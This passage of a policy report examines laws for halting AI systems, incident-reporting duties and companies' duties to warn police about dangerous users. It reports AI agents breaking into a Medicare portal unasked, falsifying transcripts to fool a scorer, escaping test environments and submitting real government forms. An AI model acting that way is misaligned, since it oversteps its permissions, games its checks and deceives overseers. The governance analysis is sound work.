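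The delay leaves the Article 79 procedure with little to enforce. According to a recital to the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the procedure covers high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that break the transparency rules. The high-risk rules are not yet in force, so for now an authority would have to find a breach of a prohibition or a transparency rule to use it. Article 82 is similarly limited, because the provisions that classify a system as high-risk have also been postponed.

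The Act's prohibitions expanded on 2 December 2026 to cover AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to systems made for that purpose, and to others that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. A national authority could therefore now use Article 79 against a "nudification" app, but probably not against a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent.

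The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure. The office has the same powers as a national authority to withdraw and recall these systems, and it can inspect premises and order a company to preserve data. To enforce its decisions, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of turnover, which appears to mean average daily turnover. For the company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day.

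### An American model that gives dangerous help

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026, researchers at a Dutch university show that a new American model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent. The developer runs the model on servers in the United States and offers it to Europeans through its own chatbot. The model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act.

The Dutch authority cannot order the developer to stop the chatbot, because the chatbot runs on the developer's own model. If the authority suspects a breach of the Act, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. If it did so on 8 December, the office would have until 8 April 2027 to reply, and would only have to state whether it intended to act. The office can also act on its own initiative, and presumably would in an obvious emergency.

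The Commission's best grounds concern the model, because the chatbot is neither high-risk nor prohibited, but the developer has arguably failed to reduce a systemic risk. If the Commission finds the researchers' evidence convincing and tells the developer on 8 December that it plans to request a withdrawal, the developer has ten working days to respond, until 22 December. The Commission could then send its request on 23 December, 16 days after the discovery. If it used the exception for urgent cases, it could send the request within a day or two.

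A more cautious Commission would evaluate the model first. If the evaluation took two months and a structured dialogue took another month, the developer's ten days would begin on 8 March and the request would follow on 23 March 2027. These durations are guesses, but nothing in the Act would require either step to be faster.

Only the developer can then carry out the withdrawal, by blocking European users from its American servers. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it after another round of findings and replies, but cannot switch the model off. The request would also cover only the European market, so a would-be poisoner elsewhere would still have access. By comparison, Anthropic disabled two models worldwide the evening it received the US export-control order.

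If a Dutch travel company used the same model in its customer assistant, the national authority would supervise that product, but none of the rules that currently apply to it prohibit giving dangerous help. If the assistant also failed to tell customers that they were talking to an AI, the authority could start the Article 79 procedure. The company could then comply by adding a notice, and the assistant could still provide the instructions for the nerve agent.

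The procedure should work better once the high-risk rules apply. Suppose another Dutch company uses the same American model in a system for sorting emergency calls, launched in January 2028, and the system starts giving callers dangerous advice. The ambulance service must suspend its use of the system as soon as it has reason to suspect the risk. If the authority opens an evaluation on 10 January, finds a breach on 7 February and allows the full 15 working days, the company has until 28 February to correct the system. The authority can ban the system on 29 February, seven weeks after opening the evaluation, and other countries can object until 29 May. The order would go to the Dutch company, and the American developer could continue to serve its other customers.

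### South Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea has a trigger much better suited to an emergency. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, a provision dating from 2020, allows the head of any central government agency to ask a developer, provider or user of an intelligent system to activate an "emergency shutdown". The agency head need only consider a shutdown necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

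An attack on hospitals could meet that test before anyone had established which rule the developer had broken. The break-in at Hugging Face probably could not, because it threatened data rather than lives. The Korean law's main weakness is that the science minister may only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown mechanism, so an agency can demand that a company use one it never had to install. Perez also doubts that the power could work in an emergency, because it is spread across every central agency with no dedicated body to exercise it.

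Korea's newer AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, did not fix this. The science minister can order an AI company to stop or correct a violation, but only after an investigation. The Act mentions the older law's emergency shutdown just once, in a provision to fund research into how to implement it.

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. According to the government's unofficial English translation, the developer and provider must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. The competent state agency can also require a suspension or recall "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail first. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility for stopping AI systems in any national law he examined.

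Vietnam's main power to stop AI systems applies only after an incident has happened. A transitional provision lets the state authority suspend or shut down a system without waiting for an incident if it decides that the system poses a risk of serious harm. This provision covers only systems that were running before the law took effect, and only during the time they have to comply. That period is 18 months in healthcare, education and finance and 12 months elsewhere, so the preventive power appears to lapse by September 2027.

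China's rules grew out of its control of online information. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that finds its generative AI service producing illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, then correct the problem, for example by retraining the model. Regulators can order the company to suspend the service if it refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. The national internet regulator can also have other agencies take technical measures against services from abroad. The Chinese government can therefore act against a foreign service without the developer's cooperation, which the European Commission cannot do under Article 93.

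A second set of Chinese measures, in force since 15 July 2026, covers AI services that interact in a human-like way. A provider that discovers a "major security threat" in its service must limit the service's functions or stop it, and keep the records. Regulators can suspend new registrations and, in serious cases, order the service to stop. That order is the more serious sanction, because the fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan even in cases of harm to life or health. Perez notes that both sets of measures target services offered to the public. Neither is well suited to a developer's internal test of hacking agents, like OpenAI's in July.

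### What the survey of forty instruments found

These laws account for six of the seven binding instruments among the forty in Perez's survey. The seventh, California's AI Transparency Act, requires a provider to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-made. The system keeps running for everyone else.

Perez included laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. He asked whether each one gave officials power to order a halt, required a private party to carry out a halt, or required a system to have a way to be halted. He also recorded whether the halt would apply to the running system, a service or its use, sales, or the development or release of a model. Of the documents he included, only the EU AI Act, Korea's 2020 provision and Vietnam's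 law provide for stopping a running system, and in the EU that power belongs to private companies.

The other 33 instruments include recommendations and promises without legal force. For instance, OpenAI's safety framework commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" capability level until suitable safeguards are specified. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached that level in hacking. It isolated the model and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls, but continued to develop the model.

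The figure of seven out of forty depends partly on what Perez chose to include. Thirteen of the forty instruments are American state laws about companion chatbots, which he counted separately although they address the same problem. Counting them as one would make the result seven out of 28. He also left out laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as driving, so the survey omits powers like the one California used to suspend Cruise's driverless cars. The survey is good evidence that laws written for AI rarely provide for stopping it, but it does not cover every power officials have over AI systems.

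His findings about the content of the seven instruments do not depend on the count. None of them covers how to coordinate a stop when several companies run different parts of the same system. The EU AI Act specifies whom each company must inform but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. None of the seven specifies who may approve a restart or what evidence they would need. Only China's 2026 measures require a company to keep records when it stops a service.

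Most of the triggers also depend on the company's judgment or on officials having already found a violation. Perez found only two triggers based on danger that did not depend on the company's assessment: imminent harm to life or body in Korea, and Vietnam's temporary power over older systems. In both countries, an official can act on a danger that the company denies, but neither law gives the official an independent way to find out about the danger.

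## Duties to report dangerous incidents to the government

Officials can order a stop only after they learn that something is wrong, and the developer usually learns first. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, points out that the public heard about the year's AI break-ins from independent researchers, hacked companies, government testers and the developers' own announcements. Several jurisdictions already had laws on reporting AI incidents, but the public learned of none of these break-ins through them.

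Reports also help officials decide whether to act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A report of a minor incident can show officials that a kind of failure is real before it injures anyone.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

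Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, had a public web portal with statistics on health spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach of this portal using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

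OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after OpenAI's email.

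Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), he said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. He announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion. KBIA dates the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents date it to June.

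The agent accessed no personal information, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data was not particularly sensitive. But the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave it a technical briefing on 22 September, more than three months after the breach.

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach. It did not know what its agent had done for up to 54 of those days, but it knew for at least the last 29. A reporting deadline can shorten only the delay after a developer learns of an incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI later apologized and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. Ordinary data-breach laws would have been little help, because they generally require the organization that holds the data to report a breach, and Services Australia,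 which held the data, did not know about this one.

### The reporting laws

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report such break-ins, according to Fischer and Presta. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process, Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The AI Kill Switch Act has a reporting clause but is still a bill. For now, the binding US duties come from the states.

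California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
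- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading its developer's or user's control. Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

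The report can be short. The developer gives the date, describes the incident plainly, explains why it qualifies and states whether it involved internal use of the model. SB 53 therefore covers unreleased models. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Members of the public can report incidents too, so a victim such as Hugging Face could file its own report, though the office does not have to review it.

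New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, use essentially the same definition but allow only 72 hours to report. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, which gives a company more room to argue that it discovered the incident only when its investigation ended.

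The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". Its definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for an initial report, counted from when the provider learns of its model's involvement. Signatories have two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

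| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, by most accounts | Duty since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Essentially the same as California | Essentially the same as California | Serious incidents; the code includes cybersecurity breaches |
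| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | See text of the Act | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | No separate deadline |
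| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Lawyers disagree about when the Illinois reporting duty begins. Wilson Sonsini says most of the law's provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also treats the provisions that start in 2028, such as the audit requirement, as exceptions. But National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists incident reporting among the duties that start on 1 January 2028. A developer would be safer preparing for the earlier date.

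### Which real incidents the laws cover

California's law would not have required a report of the Medicare breach, even if the portal had been in California. The breach injured nobody and did not involve stolen model weights or anything close to $1 billion in damage. The agent attacked an outside website, and there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI. The New York and Illinois laws would not have required a report either.

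The EU rules come closer to covering the breach. It does not clearly fit any of the harms in the Act's definition, but the code makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable. If OpenAI became aware of the breach on 12 August, an initial report would have been due by 17 August. OpenAI could still have argued that a breach exposing health-spending statistics was not serious, or that the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market.

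If every law had clearly covered the breach and the deadlines had run from 12 August, reports would have been due by 15 August in New York and Illinois and by 27 August in California. Even the California deadline would have been two weeks before OpenAI's email. The narrow definition of an incident is therefore a bigger problem than the length of the deadline.

The Hugging Face attack is a harder case for the state laws. California officials said that it did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. The best argument that it did is that the agents' falsified transcripts fall under the deception category. The law exempts deception in tests designed to elicit it, but the transcripts came from a hacking test, which is not obviously such a test. However, the falsifications seem to have been aimed at the automated scorer, while the law concerns deception that defeats a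 developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Fischer and Presta report that the office considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but they think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

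Without a clear duty to report, companies have handled incidents very differently. In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model that was supposed to practice on a copy of a US government form found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

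The laws also miss dangers from smaller models. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this finding in arguing that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, and it places no duty on developers that have trained only small models. Even a covered developer cannot see what people do with downloaded weights on their own machines, so the first reports of such a worm would have to come from its victims or security researchers.

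### California's proposal for faster and wider reporting

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California's Government Operations Agency with advice from four outside experts, proposes cutting the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. Incidents that pose an imminent danger to life already have a 24-hour limit. The report would also change the definition of a reportable incident so that developers have to disclose cases of loss of control like the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The report is dated 16 November, and Governor Gavin Newsom presented it in Washington two days later.

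If the new definition had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 14 August. The agent did something nobody had asked it to do, which suggests that the definition should cover incidents like this one. But lawmakers would have to write it carefully, because a model that ignores an instruction but stops when its operator objects is also, in a loose sense, briefly out of control.

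The case for a lower threshold rests largely on the events of 2026. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. It warns that without stronger oversight such incidents could become more frequent, and that people could lose track of how AI is developing and lose control of it. Newsom had already told state agencies in September to find a way to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An agent that escapes and harms nobody may reveal the same weakness as one that kills someone, so if the law requires a report only after a death, the government can miss an earlier warning.

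The high threshold was partly a political compromise. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) records that legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped the independent audit requirement and whistleblower protection for contractors. The November report's proposals would restore the audit requirement and the protection for contractors, and widen the list of incidents again.

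State officials would often rely on evidence from developers' reports when using the emergency shutdown power that the report also proposes. The recommendations are not binding and need the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "full incident reporting".

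### Objections to early reports

Early reports are often wrong. Hugging Face's first guesses about its attacker, for example, were incorrect. A developer that must report within 48 hours may not yet know which model was responsible or what it did.

Developers can report an incident in stages. The EU code requires an initial report followed by updates, while SB 53 allows but does not require a developer to amend its report. A first report can be useful even if it doesn't explain everything. OpenAI could have told Services Australia on 12 August that its website had a vulnerability, without yet knowing why the agent had exploited it. Instead, the vulnerability stayed open for at least another month, and a criminal could have used it. Officials should treat a first report as a reason to ask questions, and look for better evidence before they order a company to stop anything.

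Liability is a more serious objection, because a company that reports an incident may be handing evidence to a prosecutor. Australia's inquiry began after OpenAI's own email and is considering criminal charges. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, but the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. The exemption keeps a report from the public, at least at first, but does not protect the company from a lawsuit.

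GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. Similarly, an American pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA program within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, unless the violation was a crime or led to an accident. For AI, a sensible version would reduce the penalty for an incident that a developer reported promptly, but still let victims sue. Without such an incentive, a large company might risk SB 53's $1 million fine rather than report an incident that could cost it much more in court.

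Agencies may also lack the staff to read the reports. Services Australia took a day and a half to find OpenAI's email and several more days to tell the prime minister's office, so a 48-hour deadline for the company would have solved only part of the problem. OpenAI had written to a general inbox, a mistake that a law could prevent by naming one office to receive reports. But that office would still need people who could recognize an emergency on a weekend. California alleges more than 80 losses of control in its suit against OpenAI, which gives some idea of how many reports a wider definition could produce.

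Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident reports. GovAI would include near misses but require independent investigations only for more serious cases. It would also have developers preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to its source. Those two measures address slow detection. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, and no reporting deadline could have shortened that delay.

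If a company does not report an incident, one of its employees might. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

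That standard has the same weakness as the definition of an incident. The OpenAI staff who saw agents using an unauthorized message board in June 2026 would have had trouble showing that this activity threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in property. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any law, so it might have covered someone who reported a break-in. An employee who saw only the message board, before the agents attacked Hugging Face, would have had a much weaker claim to protection.

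## Duties to warn about a user who may be about to cause harm

Developers use incident reports to inform a government about how an AI model has behaved, but sometimes they learn something alarming about a person instead. Suppose a company's software flags a conversation in which a user describes shooting people in a school. The user might be planning an attack or writing a novel. The company can do nothing, close the account or tell the police. If it closes the account, it can no longer see what the user writes. Calling the police could save lives, but it could also send armed officers to the home of someone who has done nothing wrong.

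American and Canadian law mostly let AI companies decide whether to warn anyone about a user who may be about to cause harm. OpenAI had to make this decision about a user in June 2025, eight months before that user killed eight people.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

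OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". After her name became public, the company found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

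OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company said it tried not to refer too many people, partly to protect privacy and partly because an unannounced police visit can be distressing.

The decision was apparently close. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Victims who are suing OpenAI allege that the safety team recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied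 that the executive named in the suits took part in the decision. He also denied that the people making such decisions failed to prioritize safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI may have applied its own threshold correctly, since in June 2025 the attack was eight months away and not imminent in the ordinary sense. But a company that waits for imminence will miss people who take months to prepare. Nobody can know whether a referral to police would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and returned them to their lawful owner. A referral would have given them evidence of an interest in mass violence, which might have changed how they handled the next visit or the guns.

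### What OpenAI changed and what Canada proposed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would make changes itself if the company did not make them very quickly, The Logic reported.

O'Leary's letter followed two days later. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so reviewers could refer a user who had not discussed a target, a method or a time. Experts in mental health and behavior now helped with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

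OpenAI had begun revising the criteria several months before the letter, and so before the shooting, but apparently did not recheck accounts it had already banned. In March, Solomon said OpenAI would recheck old cases and refer any that met the new standard. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the company did not specifically confirm this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town for not reporting the account.

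These changes are voluntary, and OpenAI could reverse them. On 10 June, the Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). It would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would have to direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a person.

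The bill's chatbot provisions do not require the company to tell the police. The company must give a new Digital Safety Commission its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and report how many times it notified them, which agencies it told and in what circumstances. It must publish most of this information. A company with no criteria could therefore comply by reporting that it had none. Regulations could later require further measures when a user expresses an intention to cause harm, conceivably including a duty to call the police.

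It is also uncertain which chatbots the bill covers. The law firm Osler finds in *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* that ChatGPT and Claude meet four of the five parts of the definition. The least certain part is whether a system can simulate "a sustained human-like relationship". Because the bill's definition depends on what a system can do, not what its maker intended, general-purpose assistants will probably qualify.

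Bill C-34 was not yet law on 5 December. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. After that, the bill must pass its remaining stages in the House and then the Senate.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short, and in September asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable. In CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the Vancouver lawyer Michael Shapray suggested that a new offense could cover recklessness or willful blindness about what an AI program was capable of. A company that feared prosecution for ignoring a threat would have a strong reason to report it, even though such an offense would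 not mention warnings.

### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty to protect

In American law, a person generally has no duty to control someone else's behavior or to warn the people it might endanger. US prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with conspiracy after he allegedly discussed the Tumbler Ridge attack with Van Rootselaar for months. The charge is based on allegations that he gave her advice and money, and silence alone would not normally have been a crime.

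The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, decided he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

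The court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Even then, therapists can avoid liability by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

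It is unclear whether an AI company has such a relationship with its users. It has not agreed to treat them, its reviewers are not their clinicians, and it may know little more about a user than an email address and an approximate location. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this argument to a federal court in California on 18 November, saying that the court should not hold it to a psychotherapist's standard.

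The plaintiffs have a reasonable answer, because courts also consider how much a defendant knew and how much control it had. OpenAI searches conversations for signs of violence, has people read the worst ones and can ban the user. A telephone company does none of this with its customers' calls. But OpenAI's control is weak, since Van Rootselaar opened another account. If a court applied California's rule about identifiable victims by analogy, the plaintiffs would also have to show that the June 2025 conversations pointed to people at the school, which would be difficult.

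Poddar's psychologist called the police, but Poddar still killed Tarasoff. If a company can meet its duty to warn by sending the police one message, the duty might protect the company more than anyone else.

### When companies may or must tell the authorities

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store the public's electronic communications from disclosing their contents. In an emergency, the Act allows but does not require a company to give relevant communications to a government body, if the company believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosing them without delay.

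It is unclear whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot, because Congress wrote it with messages between people in mind. If it doesn't cover them, it doesn't prevent their disclosure. Either way, it creates no duty to warn. The Act also defines a government body as an American one, so the emergency exception does not clearly cover a call from OpenAI to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The company could go through the FBI, or argue that the user had consented in advance. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the United States and Europe already allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public.

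Canada's private-sector privacy law has a similar emergency exception, but a company that uses it must promptly tell the person in writing that it has disclosed their information, even if that person is a suspected attacker.

American law does require a provider that actually knows of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to do so can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. OpenAI sent the center about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, so an AI company can handle mandatory reporting on a large scale.

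Reports of planned violence would be harder to get right than reports of illegal images. An illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, and software can match it against a list of known images. Violent text is usually legal, and the danger depends on whether its author intends to act on it. Even with images, Stanford researchers found in 2024 that police struggled to pick out the urgent cases from the large number of reports they received.

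Congress did not require companies to search for abuse material. If it had, courts might have treated the searches as the government's own and required a warrant. Because searching is voluntary, companies report very different amounts. In 2023, Apple sent 267 reports, while Meta's services sent tens of millions. The companies offer different services, but a duty to report only the material a company knows about also gives it a reason not to search.

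The European Union imposes the broadest duty. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of anything that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The duty applies even without proof that the crime is imminent or a named victim. If about a dozen employees are debating whether to call the police, the company probably has such a suspicion.

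Whether Article 18 applies to chatbots appears unsettled. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. ChatGPT keeps a user's past messages and uploaded files so that the user can return to them, which sounds like hosting. OpenAI could reply that users come for answers, that the storage is incidental, and that the answers are not information the user provided. The argument for hosting seems stronger for saved conversations, which are where reviewers would find a threat. Like the American law on abuse material, the Act imposes no general duty to monitor users.

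California's SB 53 does not require AI developers to warn about a user who plans to shoot people. Its 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger to life applies only to a "critical safety incident", and the law's definition of that term does not cover such a plan.

### The lawsuits that could create a duty

Courts could create a duty to warn before legislators do. British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 21 September. They allege negligence, "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" and a defective product, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. They want damages, including the cost of a new school, and an injunction to prevent a similar tragedy. Survivors, witnesses and victims' families had already filed 37 suits.

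OpenAI argues that the Tumbler Ridge suits belong in Canada because the witnesses and most of the evidence about what caused the shooting are there. In its motion, quoted in MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company says the cases will overlap with Canada's examination of "its own institutions and policy choices". If the judge agrees, the California court may never decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

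A Florida court may have to decide a similar question. Victims of an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University allege that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). By 25 November, the company had asked the court to dismiss the amended suits too (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The Florida plaintiffs face a harder task in establishing a duty to warn than the Tumbler Ridge victims, whose case rests on OpenAI's own staff having read the conversations and banned the account.

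A victory for the plaintiffs would leave companies with an unclear rule. A jury could find that OpenAI should have called the police about one account without saying which accounts it should report in future, or how quickly. An injunction could specify both but would bind only OpenAI, and a settlement would create no rule.

### Why most alarms are false

People who plan violence are so rare that even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose an AI service has one billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence, and its detector flags 90% of the planners and 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag 900 planners, miss 100, and wrongly flag about 100,000 other users. If the company passed every flag to the police, they would investigate about 111 innocent people for each planner.

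Human review helps a great deal. If reviewers read every flagged conversation, recognized 80% of the planners and correctly dismissed 99% of the innocent users, the company would refer 720 planners and 1,000 innocent people. About 42% of its referrals would be correct. But the reviewers would also dismiss 180 planners whom the detector had caught.

The company could also raise the detector's threshold so that it flags only stronger signs of danger. Suppose it then catches 50% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.001% of everyone else.

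| Method | Planners referred | Innocent people referred | Share of referrals that are right | Planners missed |
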